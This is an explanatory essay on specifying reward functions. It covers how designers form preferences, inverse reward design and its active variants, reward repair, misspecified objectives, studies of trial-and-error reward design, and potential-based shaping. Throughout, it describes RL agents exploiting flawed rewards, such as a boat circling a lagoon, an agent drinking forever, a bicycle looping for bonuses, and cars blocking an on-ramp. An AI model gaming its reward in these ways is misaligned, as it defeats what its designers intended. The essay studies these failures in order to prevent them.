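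A designer can specify an aim badly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* concedes that there are no straightforward criteria for doing it well and that it is often unclear when the work is finished. This is one reason why many social scientists assume that people cannot reason about their final ends. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson answered that a person can judge a specification by its "fit", meaning how well it coheres with their other commitments. Two designers with different commitments could therefore both reason well and reach different rules about jigsaws.

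Donald Schön described how this happens in practice in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). In one of his cases, an architecture student can't get the shape of her school building to fit an awkward slope. Her teacher sketches a layout over her plans, looks at how it affects the rest of the building and revises his ideas of what the building should be like. Schön argued that professionals define a problem while solving it, because they find out which features of a situation matter by trying to change it. Similarly, the robot's designer might not have thought of "things in use" as a category before seeing the puzzle on its tray.

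### Testing the four accounts

These accounts lead to different predictions about whether a designer's verdict depends on the order in which they see exploits, whether designers with the same brief agree, and whether a verdict recorded beforehand matches the later one. Researchers could measure all three.

| Account of preferences | Does order matter? | Do designers agree? | Does the earlier verdict match? |
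|---|---|---|---|
| Complete from the start | No, given time to think | If they want the same things | Yes, given time to think |
| Discovered through experience | Early on, but not in the end | Increasingly, if they have the same tastes | Often not at first, but verdicts settle |
| Constructed when asked | Yes | If they meet the question in the same way | If the question comes in the same way both times |
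| Specified from a vague aim | Possibly, in borderline cases | In clear cases | In clear cases |

An informal observation by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman shows that the test of order needs care. He and Tversky had asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already bought, or after losing the same amount of cash. In an email that Sugden published, Kahneman recalled how people answered when asked both questions in a row. Those asked about the lost ticket first often refused to buy another, then said they would buy one after losing cash. Those asked about the lost cash first said they would buy in both cases.

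The answer about the lost ticket therefore depended on the order of the questions, which suggests that people constructed their preference. But Kahneman thought people regarded the answer about cash as truer to themselves, so one order may have helped them find that preference sooner. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show two groups of designers the sandwich and the jigsaw in opposite orders, then ask everyone for new verdicts. A lasting difference between the groups' verdicts would suggest that the order had shaped what they wanted.

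Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, ran an experiment much like this with an unpleasant mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink. He randomly assigned 200 students to 32 small markets. After tasting a sample, they said how much they would need to be paid to drink 60 millilitres. The middle figure in each market became the price, and anyone who had asked for less drank the mixture and was paid that price. They did this six times.

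People can't learn how much they dislike vinegar from another person's price. If the students were discovering their own tastes, the average bids in different markets should have stayed alike, because the students were assigned to markets at random. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17 percent of the variation in bids, which is about what chance would produce. By the sixth round they accounted for 57 percent, because bids within each market had moved closer together while the market averages had moved apart.

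This is good evidence that experience can shape preferences instead of revealing them, although it concerns prices for a strange drink. Tufano also reports two limits. His attempt to shift the students' first bids by showing them arbitrary prices had no significant effect, and another recent experiment had found no significant pull towards the market price.

Agreement between designers is easier to measure but harder to interpret. If ten designers with the same brief all reject the sandwich, the brief and common sense probably determined their answer, though they may agree only because they all saw the same photograph. If they disagree about the jigsaw, the brief didn't determine the answer, but each designer may still have had a firm opinion from the start. Measuring agreement tests whether the brief contains an answer, and a researcher needs the other two tests to learn whether each designer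 had one.

### "I always meant that"

A designer who rejects an exploit will often say they always meant to exclude it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave a reason to distrust such remarks. He had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them an ending. Whether or not that ending was true, they judged it to have been more likely from the start than people who were told no ending did. They were largely unaware of this effect, which psychologists call hindsight bias, and still overestimated the likelihood when he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome.

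In a related study, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events. Afterwards, if students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they had. These studies concern memories of predictions rather than intentions, but a designer has the same difficulty setting aside what they now know, and usually has no comparable written record to check.

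Some invented figures show how weak the remark is as evidence. Suppose a designer with a settled view would say "I always meant that" 95 percent of the time, and a designer who decided on the spot would say it 80 percent of the time. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, hearing the remark raises the probability of a settled view only to 54 percent. Suppose instead that designers write down their verdicts in advance. A settled designer's note would match the later verdict 95 percent of the time, and an undecided designer's would match half the time by chance. A match would raise the probability of a settled view to 66 percent. Five independent remarks would raise it to 70 percent, and five independent matches would raise it to 96 percent.

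Recording verdicts in advance also has problems. A designer asked about a jigsaw in a cupboard may form an opinion only because of the question, then repeat it later to be consistent. The description may leave out a detail that affects the verdict, such as the tray that kept the pieces in place. Nobody can ask about an exploit that nobody has imagined, though a colleague could invent a range of cases and hope that one resembles what the system eventually does.

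### Can an early exploit steer the designer?

If the designer's preferences are complete or waiting to be discovered, they are a fixed target. Each good correction brings the reward function closer to it, and it makes sense to ask how far away the designer still is. Inverse reward design, a method that treats a written reward function as evidence of the intended one, assumes such a target. If the designer has to make a vague aim specific, the target is more like a region. Hiding the sandwich is outside it, but several different rules about the jigsaw may be inside, and the designer could settle on any of them without making a mistake.

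Constructed preferences raise a more troubling possibility, which is that the exploits a designer happens to see first will influence what they end up wanting. Tufano gives a simple equation for how his students' bids might move:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + θ(pₜ₋₁ − bₜ₋₁)

Here b is a person's bid, p is the last price they saw and θ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the price influences them. In the robot example, b is the number of objects the designer will tolerate in cupboards and p is the number the robot last hid. If θ is one half, a designer who starts at 4 and sees the robot hide 20 objects one evening and 2 the next will move to 12 and then to 7. If the robot hides 2 objects first and then 20, the same designer will move to 3 and then to 11.5.

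In this model the latest example counts most, so the influence of an early exploit would fade if later examples didn't depend on it. But in training they do. Suppose the designer has come to tolerate 12 hidden objects and changes the reward to penalise hiding more. The robot still earns the most by hiding as many as it can without penalty, so it hides 12. The designer sees exactly what they already tolerate, so their tolerance stays at 12. The students' markets had a similar loop, since each price came from their own bids. Real designers may also recoil from an exploit. One might turn against cupboards altogether because of the sandwich, for example, and write a reward that could prevent the robot from showing them anything better.

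Some evidence suggests that such influences are short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2008) studied how people's preferences shift while they are making a decision, and found that the shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and are not bound by them later. A designer could therefore wait a week and look at the cupboard again. But if the designer changed the reward function on the night, the robot will go on learning from a preference that the designer may no longer have.

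Kahneman believed that people can often say which of their conflicting answers they trust, for example the one they gave when they were calm and had time to think. The designer could then aim for that answer, even if their verdicts vary with the circumstances. Sugden doubts that people's judgments about which answer to trust are stable enough for this. Kahneman accepted that for some questions there is no answer people trust more. When people discover that they have chosen differently depending on whether a problem counts lives saved or lives lost, he wrote, they are "dumbfounded", and neither answer feels truer. If the designer feels the same way about the jigsaw, further questioning won't reveal the correct reward for putting it away, because the designer doesn't yet have one.

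## Can a written objective be treated as evidence of the intended one?

A tidying robot that hides half a sandwich in a cupboard has treated its reward function as a complete definition of what the designer wants. It could instead treat the function as evidence. The designer wrote it with certain situations in mind and was satisfied with how it worked in them, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations and poor evidence of what they want in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a calculation an agent can carry out.

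In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. If the robot later comes across lava and follows the function literally, it may drive straight through. But on the maps Alice had in mind, a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to exactly the same behaviour as hers. A robot that knows which maps those were can work out that her reward function is no evidence of whether she minds it driving through lava.

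People reason in much the same way when they talk. "Some of the apples are red" usually means that some aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, an agent can learn from the reward functions that a designer could have written but didn't, as long as they would have made a difference.

### From a choice to a probability

The calculation starts with a model of how designers choose. A designer has a true reward function, with weights w*, and has to pick a written one, with weights w̃, from a set of candidates. Each weight multiplies a feature of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let φ(w̃) be the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. To find the true value of that behaviour, multiply each feature by its true weight and add up the results, which gives w*·φ(w̃). The model assumes that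 designers tend to choose written rewards whose behaviour they value:

P(w̃ | w*) = exp(β w*·φ(w̃)) / Z(w*)

Here β is the designer's reliability. When β is 0 the designer picks at random, and when it is very large the designer almost always picks the best candidate. The normalising term Z(w*) is the sum of exp(β w*·φ(w′)) over every candidate w′, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The agent sees w̃ and wants to know w*, so it applies Bayes' rule:

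P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ(w̃)) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the prior, or how probable each true reward seemed before the designer chose anything. The agent ends up with a probability for every candidate objective instead of a single objective.

The normalising term takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to work out how it would behave under every reward function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of those reward functions. The other treats the written reward as if the designer had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times, then applies inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour.

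### A boat race with two possible objectives

An invented version of the CoastRunners race illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose the designer has tried two reward functions on a course with a lagoon and watched what the boat did under each.

| Written reward | What the boat does | Finish | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | Circles the lagoon | 0 | 1.0 |
| Points plus a finishing bonus | Finishes the race | 1 | 0.8 |

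The designer values finishing under hypothesis A and points under hypothesis B. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, and β is 2. The designer picks the bonus.

P(bonus | A) = e^(2×1) / (e^(2×1) + e^(2×0)) ≈ 0.88

P(bonus | B) = e^(2×0.8) / (e^(2×0.8) + e^(2×1)) ≈ 0.40

P(A | bonus) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.69

The probability that the designer cares about finishing rises from 0.5 to 0.69. It doesn't rise further because a designer who wanted points would lose only 0.2 by choosing the bonus, and a fairly unreliable designer might easily do that.

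The normalising term Z matters even in this small example. Suppose the game gave every boat an extra point at the start. Without dividing by Z, the weight on B would rise from e^1.6 to e^3.6, and the probability of A would fall to about 0.17, although the designer had made the same choice for the same reasons. Dividing by Z cancels the extra point, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

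On a course without a lagoon, the boat would finish the race and score the same points under either reward. A designer would be equally likely to write either one, whether they valued finishing or points, so both likelihoods would be 0.5 and A would stay at 0.5. The agent learns from the designer's choice only because the lagoon makes the two rewards produce different behaviour. An exploit is useful evidence here for the same reason, since it distinguishes between objectives that ordinary racing did not.

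### Planning for the worst plausible objective

An agent that is unsure of its objective still has to act. If it maximises the average reward over all the candidates, it behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average, and the uncertainty makes no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent draw a set of candidate weights from its distribution and choose the behaviour ξ that does best under the least favourable of them:

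ξ* = argmax over ξ of (min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ))

In the boat race, finishing is worth 1 under hypothesis A and 0.8 under hypothesis B, so its worst case is 0.8. Circling is worth 0 under A, so its worst case is no better than 0. The cautious boat therefore finishes, as long as its sample includes both hypotheses.

This rule's choice depends on where zero is set on each scale. If one point is subtracted from every boat's score, finishing is worth −0.2 under B, while circling is worth 0 under both hypotheses, so the cautious boat now circles. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured each reward against a reference, and the average behaviour from the training environment worked best as the reference. Measured against a normal finish, the worst case is −1 for circling and 0 for finishing, wherever zero is set on the points scale, so the boat finishes again.

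They tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of terrain in training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. An agent that followed the written reward literally might head for the lava, while the cautious agent went to a target that registered on both sensors. In a harder version, the agent received 50 numbers for each square and had no lava detector.

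The cautious agent reliably avoided lava in the simple versions. It also avoided lava in the harder version, but much less well when the written reward depended on a terrain classifier that could mistake lava for a target. No human designer took part, and the researchers drew many of the written rewards at random.

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid lava, but it will also miss a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the distribution to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer next.

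### Asking about second-best behaviour

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out that a designer's final choice reveals only what they consider best. In their example, Alice is writing a reward for a program that buys plane tickets. She starts with a penalty for price, sees the program choose a $6 flight with a stop, and adds a penalty for stops. The program then picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She also dislikes overnight flights, but the program never picked one during training, so her reward includes no penalty for them.

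Their method offers Alice a choice between two reward functions, neither of them good. With one, the program would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. When she picks the second, the program learns that avoiding a night flight is worth more to her than the $2 difference in price. A designer with five candidate rewards could pick any of the five as the best, but could rank all of them in 120 different orders.

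The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first term favours questions whose answers the program can't predict. The second removes questions whose answers would be unpredictable even if the program knew what the designer wanted, because the designer would be guessing. In the boat race, choosing between the two rewards on the lagoon course provides about 0.19 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. On the course without a lagoon, the answer is completely unpredictable but provides no information.

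Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a reward function an agent builds from a designer's k-bit message can carry at most k bits of information about the true reward function. A choice between two reward functions therefore conveys at most one bit of information, however carefully the designer makes it.

Mindermann and colleagues tested their questions on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 grid containing 20 objects to approach or avoid. The program started with a million possible true rewards in most experiments, asked 20 questions and was then tested in 100 new environments. Even small questions chosen at random outperformed ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and questions chosen to be informative did better still. In another question format, the designer adjusted one or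 a few weights while the program fixed the others.

The answers came from a simulated designer with a known true reward, whose errors followed the formula the program assumed, with the same β of 0.5. Real designers' errors won't fit the formula as closely. The method also cannot learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training, such as lava, though it can help with features that do, such as overnight flights.

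### Looking for courses with lagoons

The lagoon calculation suggests another approach, keeping the designer's task the same but changing the environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) starts from the observation that designers revise a reward whenever they come across an environment where it fails. The program it describes is designed to prompt these revisions earlier. After the designer writes a reward, the program updates its distribution over true rewards and proposes the environment in which a new reward from the designer would be most informative. Given a choice of boat courses, it should propose the one with the lagoon.

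They tested the method on a simplified car that had to merge into the left lane of a highway. In each round, the program took about four minutes to compare 64 candidate scenes using 500 sampled reward functions. With simulated designers, the method did better than choosing scenes at random or choosing ones that looked difficult, with cars and obstacles close together. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the current reward made the car crash.

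He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own university, who produced 36 reward designs over four rounds of revision. Since no true reward was available, they counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong lane. The rewards that experts wrote for the program's scenes led to the fewest violations on average. In several scenes, the experts also identified clear failures, such as narrow misses, that broke none of the seven rules, so a designer who searched only for rule violations would have overlooked them.

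This study is small and uses a toy problem, but it is unusual in this line of work because people wrote the rewards. Its search was limited to scenes with two other vehicles and two traffic cones on a three-lane road, so the program could never propose a scene with a pedestrian. Somebody still has to imagine the kinds of things that might go wrong, even if a program can find the particular arrangement in which they do.

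A more recent method keeps the written reward and learns a correction to it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill train an agent on the designer's reward and ask a person to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which may be quite poor. If the person prefers the reference, the method mostly lowers the reward for the agent's behaviour rather than raising it for the reference's. They reason that most known exploits come from rewards that value some behaviour too highly. For the boat, a designer could compare circling in the lagoon with a slow but complete lap, and the correction would lower the reward for circling.

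They tried this in four simulations that researchers use to study reward hacking. In one, a reward for average speed leads self-driving cars to block a highway on-ramp so nobody else can merge. The method matched or beat every alternative within the allowed number of comparisons, and it usually needed fewer comparisons. In an insulin-dosing simulation, however, performance eventually got worse when the researchers kept training on the repaired reward, so the repair may have left a loophole that took longer to find. Here too, all the preferences came from a known true reward.

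### When the designer chooses badly

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer wrote a reward that produces reasonably good behavior in the training environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list this among the method's restrictive assumptions. None of their four simulations satisfies it, and neither does the original CoastRunners reward.

Suppose the designer of the invented boat race picked the points-only reward without ever seeing the boat circle. An agent that knows about the lagoon, and assumes the designer did too, will take the choice of reward as evidence that the designer probably wanted circling. The likelihood of choosing points is 0.12 under A and 0.60 under B, so the probability of A falls from 0.5 to 0.17. The error grows if the agent trusts the designer more. With β at 5, the probability of A falls below 1 percent.

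The fix is to use the environment the designer had in mind. If they pictured a course where points and progress go together, their choice gives no evidence about lagoons, and A stays at 0.5. The method allows for this in principle, since it defines the training environment as the one the designer expected, but somebody has to record which situations the designer had considered, and the simulator contains many that they hadn't.

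Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, build a method around the designer's mistaken beliefs. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and its supervisor mixes up which is which. They prove that in such cases there may be no reward function that both works for the robot and looks right to the supervisor, and conclude that looking for a single true one makes no sense. The example depends on rewarding the robot for which switch it presses. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, the same reward would work under both sets of beliefs. The supervisor also knows which state they want, so the proof shows that a designer can have a settled aim without having a correct reward.

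Their method tries to recover the designer's expectations about which states the robot should reach and which it should avoid. It considers the plans that the designer would think optimal, and works out which states all of them visit and which states none of them visit. If the robot can't meet all of these expectations in the real environment, it asks whether it has to visit or avoid particular states. On maps of 11 by 11 squares where the designer was wrong about the obstacles, the robot asked about 12 questions on average and broke no expectations, while a modified version of inverse reward design broke six.

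The comparison favors the new method, because Mechergui and Sreedharan tested inverse reward design without its probability calculation and without letting it ask questions. Their own method assumes that the robot already knows the designer's mistaken beliefs and always receives correct answers. Still, asking "do I need to avoid this?" is a sensible response to a designer who has misunderstood the environment, and people can often answer that question more easily than they can choose between two sets of weights.

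### When the true objective is not on the list

Bayes' rule can only distribute probability among the hypotheses it starts with. If the boat's designer wants a stylish race but the agent considers only finishing and scoring points, the probabilities of those two will still add up to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward.

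In one experiment by Mindermann and colleagues, a program questioned a simulated designer whose true reward depended on combinations of features. The program asked only about simple rewards that added features up, but it still did well when it allowed for the true reward being more complex. When it assumed that the true reward was also a simple sum, more answers made it confident without bringing it closer to what the designer wanted, and it performed badly in new environments.

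One repair is for the agent to infer β, which the earlier methods treat as a fixed number. If someone's behaviour makes sense under one of the agent's hypotheses, that hypothesis will fit best with a high β. If the behaviour looks almost random under every hypothesis, β will be low for all of them, and the agent should treat this as evidence that its list is missing something. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, suggest that the robot should then stop and ask, or ignore the input.

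In one of their examples, a robot arm learns to move a cup and considers three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A simulated demonstration keeps the cup away from a person's body, but distance from the body is not one of those features. The robot correctly ends up with nearly equal probabilities for all its objectives, at the lowest values of β. An earlier paper from the project, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), reports that this kind of caution reduced unintended learning when people physically corrected a robot.

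The warning becomes less reliable as the list of hypotheses grows. Bobu and colleagues point out that if a model is flexible enough, some objective plus a little noise will explain almost any single demonstration, and it takes a lot of varied input to show that no objective explains all of it. A written reward function is a single input, so β is unlikely to reveal much from it. A series of revised rewards would be more useful, particularly if the designer keeps making changes that no set of weights can explain.

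Once the designer knows what is missing, adding it is fairly simple. He and Dragan recalculate the whole distribution with the new feature included, using all the rewards the designer has written so far. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to prevent the omission. Their process breaks a task described in ordinary language into basic objectives, derives measurable outcomes from them, and then collects preferences to set the weights. This gives the designer a reason to think about lava before choosing the weights, though a designer who forgets lava may also leave it out of the objectives.

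### When the designer has not decided

He and Dragan write that their method does not need a unique true reward and that they used one only for evaluation. But their formal set-up assumes that some reward function gives the desired behaviour in every environment, and the program chooses scenes to identify that function. The other methods that learn from designers' choices also assume a fixed target.

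The assumption does little harm until the agent asks the designer about the objective. If the boat's designer has never thought about ramming, the agent will have no evidence about it either way and, if it plans for the worst case, will avoid contact where it can. This is reasonable whether the designer has an unspoken objection or no opinion.

Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses, that ramming is acceptable and that it is not, and assumes that a designer with either view gives the matching answer 88 percent of the time. An undecided designer in effect tosses a coin. After five answers, the closest possible split is three to two, and even that leaves the agent 88 percent sure of one hypothesis. There is a 3 in 8 chance that the answers split four to one or five to zero, which makes the agent more than 99 percent sure. After a hundred answers, the agent will usually be almost certain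 of the designer's view of ramming, even though the designer has none.

The information-gain formula makes this worse, although it is supposed to remove questions on which the designer would be guessing. It estimates how much the designer would guess by assuming that one of the candidate rewards on the list is the true one. Every reward on this list implies a definite answer to questions about ramming, so the formula will rate those questions as highly informative and the agent will keep asking them.

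Letting the agent consider a third hypothesis, that the designer is answering at random, partly fixes the problem. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, a three-to-two split gives the random one a probability of 74 percent, while five identical answers give it 6 percent. This is the same idea as inferring β, and a low β is ambiguous here too. The designer may have no view, may be answering carelessly, or may have a firm view about something the questions leave out, such as the boats' speed. Repeating identical questions would help to identify carelessness and indecision, and varying the speed would show whether speed was the missing feature.

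Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, take a step in this direction by giving each feature its own β. Someone teaching a robot to carry a cup past a laptop might always keep the cup upright but vary its distance from the laptop. They may not care about the distance, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In the formula, each feature's β and weight appear only as a product, so a β of zero and a weight of zero fit the demonstrations equally well. The robot therefore names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In simulation and with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered people's rewards significantly better than random ones.

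Someone who has never considered the laptop would produce the same scattered demonstrations. They may form a preference only in response to the robot's request, but Merker and colleagues would still say the new demonstrations revealed it.

Results are firmer for people who are still discovering a fixed preference. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a program that recommends films to someone who is still finding out which they like. They assume only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero over time. A program that recommends the person's last choice will then do almost as well as the person. But no program is guaranteed to learn how much the person likes each film, because someone who has found a favourite may reveal little about the rest. Designers need this kind of information to set penalties,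 because knowing that a clean win is best does not tell them how much worse it is to win by ramming. A program can learn it if the person keeps making mistakes in a regular pattern, choosing worse options less often.

A different fix is needed when the designer's aim changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines a person's reward function by how they would evaluate things in their current state of mind, so the same person can have several over time. An agent that pools a designer's choices from before and after a change will find them inconsistent and may attribute the inconsistency to a low β. Recording when each choice was made and inferring a separate objective for each period would avoid that mistake, but it would not settle which objective the agent should follow. The paper takes the different reward functions as given.

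A subtler problem arises when an undecided designer makes a decision. Suppose they rule that a light nudge is acceptable in a crowded channel. Inverse reward design would treat the ruling as evidence of what they had always wanted, and might reinterpret their earlier rewards and lower its estimate of how much they mind other kinds of contact. These inferences are unjustified if the designer only settled the question when they made the ruling. In that case, the agent should obey the ruling in crowded channels from then on and remain as uncertain as before about everything the designer has yet to consider.

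## How can repairing one exploit at a time go wrong?

In practice, most designers learn from exploits without formal inference. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 percent said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues found that trial and error often goes wrong even for people who know exactly what they want.

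### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

In one study, researchers watched 30 people design rewards for a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls in between. At each of 200 steps it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

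The participants, more than half of them doctoral students, came from four American research universities and had all studied or used reinforcement learning. They had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They thought aloud as they worked, and those whose agents finished in the top ten won $10.

The participants could have used the score as the reward, with 0 for hungry and 1 for not hungry. All the available algorithms could learn from that. But 97 percent of participants added some shaping, and on average they tried 4.1 different reward functions. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well as the best possible policy. With the food and water in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the rewards passed. With the food and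 water as far apart as possible, only 47 percent did, so the other 53 percent failed to encode the task. The layout changed each time a participant trained a new agent, and anyone who got easy layouts would have seen nothing wrong.

One participant, P25, reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worse to be only hungry, worse still to be only thirsty, and worst to be both.

| Agent's condition | True score | P25's reward |
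|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

This looks reasonable as a ranking, although it penalises an agent that is fed but thirsty, which the true score counts as a success. But the agent maximises its total reward over the whole game, and it can collect about 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance on the grid P25 used. The agent earns 2.7 on the way there, then about 10 from eating until it becomes thirsty, which takes ten steps on average. It then loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The round trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4. The best policy under P25's reward is therefore to drink forever, and its true score is zero.

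A designer who saw the agent standing at the water might lower the 0.3 to 0. With the food this far away, that wouldn't be enough. A successful trip would now earn about 1, which is 10 for eating minus 9 for the walk back. But the agent has only a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. If it gets thirsty first, it has to turn back and loses at least 1, so on average it still does better at the water. The designer would also have to change the penalty for being hungry and thirsty, and would find this out only after another round of training.

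P25's approach was typical. Booth and colleagues report that 83 percent of participants chose rewards by judging how good each condition was, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. P23, who did mention this, explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. P23 still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that condition, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

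The researchers told participants what counted as success, so the failures in this study were errors in encoding a known goal. People made these errors even though they had only four numbers to choose. A long series of revisions is therefore weak evidence that a designer was working out what they wanted. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one game, and that a true measure is hard to specify in many real tasks.

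Two follow-up studies, with 11 practitioners each, also gave participants the goal. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants chose between reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, aiming to satisfy another person's preferences. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), they adjusted the reward for landing a simulated spacecraft to suit an expert. Both studies test a measure of how well a reward function matches the other person's preferences. Such a measure might catch a mistake like P25's, but only after someone has settled what those preferences are.

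### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Trial and error can also fit a reward function too closely to the algorithm that was learning from it. Booth and colleagues studied 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. They used standard versions of three algorithms to test every function these participants had tried. Fifteen of the 22 had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. With one algorithm, for example, a function that participant P20 discarded scored 138,092 over 5,000 training games, while the one P20 submitted scored 1,031.

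Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, which may be a little harsh. The participants' job was to find a good combination of reward and algorithm, so they had no reason to care how the reward would work with a different algorithm. With three algorithms and several discarded reward functions, there were also many chances for a discarded function to outperform the chosen one.

A larger experiment without participants is more convincing. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by the true scores the agents achieved, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate.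 Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the better of two reward functions in one setting is also better in the other only 53.5 percent of the time. For 107 of the participants' own reward functions, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Each ranking used only ten agents per reward function, and noise pulls such correlations towards zero. But some of the differences were real. When the researchers trained 1,000 more agents in each setting on one of the most extreme examples, that reward function still scored at least four times as much with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99.

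A designer who repairs a reward function until the agent behaves well has tested it only with that agent's learning algorithm. The function may fail with a better algorithm, as the check for reaching the Oracle in NetHack did. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to state the task and one to help the algorithm learn it.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Designers can use a shaping formula that leaves the best policy unchanged for the version of the reward that helps the algorithm learn. Ng, Harada and Russell discovered this formula while explaining some well-known failures of reward shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999).

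In a 2016 lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a short path. Every move loses 1 point, except the one that reaches the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. With no time limit, it can collect more than 100 points this way without ever arriving. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a real case in 1998. They rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but didn't penalise it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

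The cure is to take away 3 for each move in the wrong direction. The formula of Ng and colleagues does the same for any task. The score φ(s) that it gives each situation, called a potential, works like height on a map, and the agent gains when it climbs and loses when it descends. If the discount factor γ is 1, a loop from A to B to C and back to A earns:

[φ(B) − φ(A)] + [φ(C) − φ(B)] + [φ(A) − φ(C)] = 0

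Each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. A loop of any length therefore cancels. If γ is less than 1, a route's total of γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀) gets closer to −φ(s₀) as the run gets longer, as long as the potentials stay within some limit. Writing V for the long-run value of a policy π from situation s, and V′ for its value with the bonuses included:

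V′(π, s) = V(π, s) − φ(s)

The bonuses change every policy's value by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and a nearly optimal one stays nearly optimal.

In Hungry Thirsty, a designer could use the true score as the task reward and give a potential of 0.3 to every state where the agent is not thirsty. With γ at 1, the agent would earn 0.3 when it quenched its thirst and lose 0.3 when it became thirsty again, but earn nothing for standing at the water. The game stops after 200 steps, so the agent could still gain up to 0.3 by not being thirsty at the end. Setting the potential to zero when the game ends would remove that incentive.

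Many algorithms keep an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based bonuses learns in the same way as an agent without them whose initial estimates include the potentials. The designer is in effect supplying a first guess, which experience then corrects. Learning is faster if the guess is good and can be slower if it is bad.

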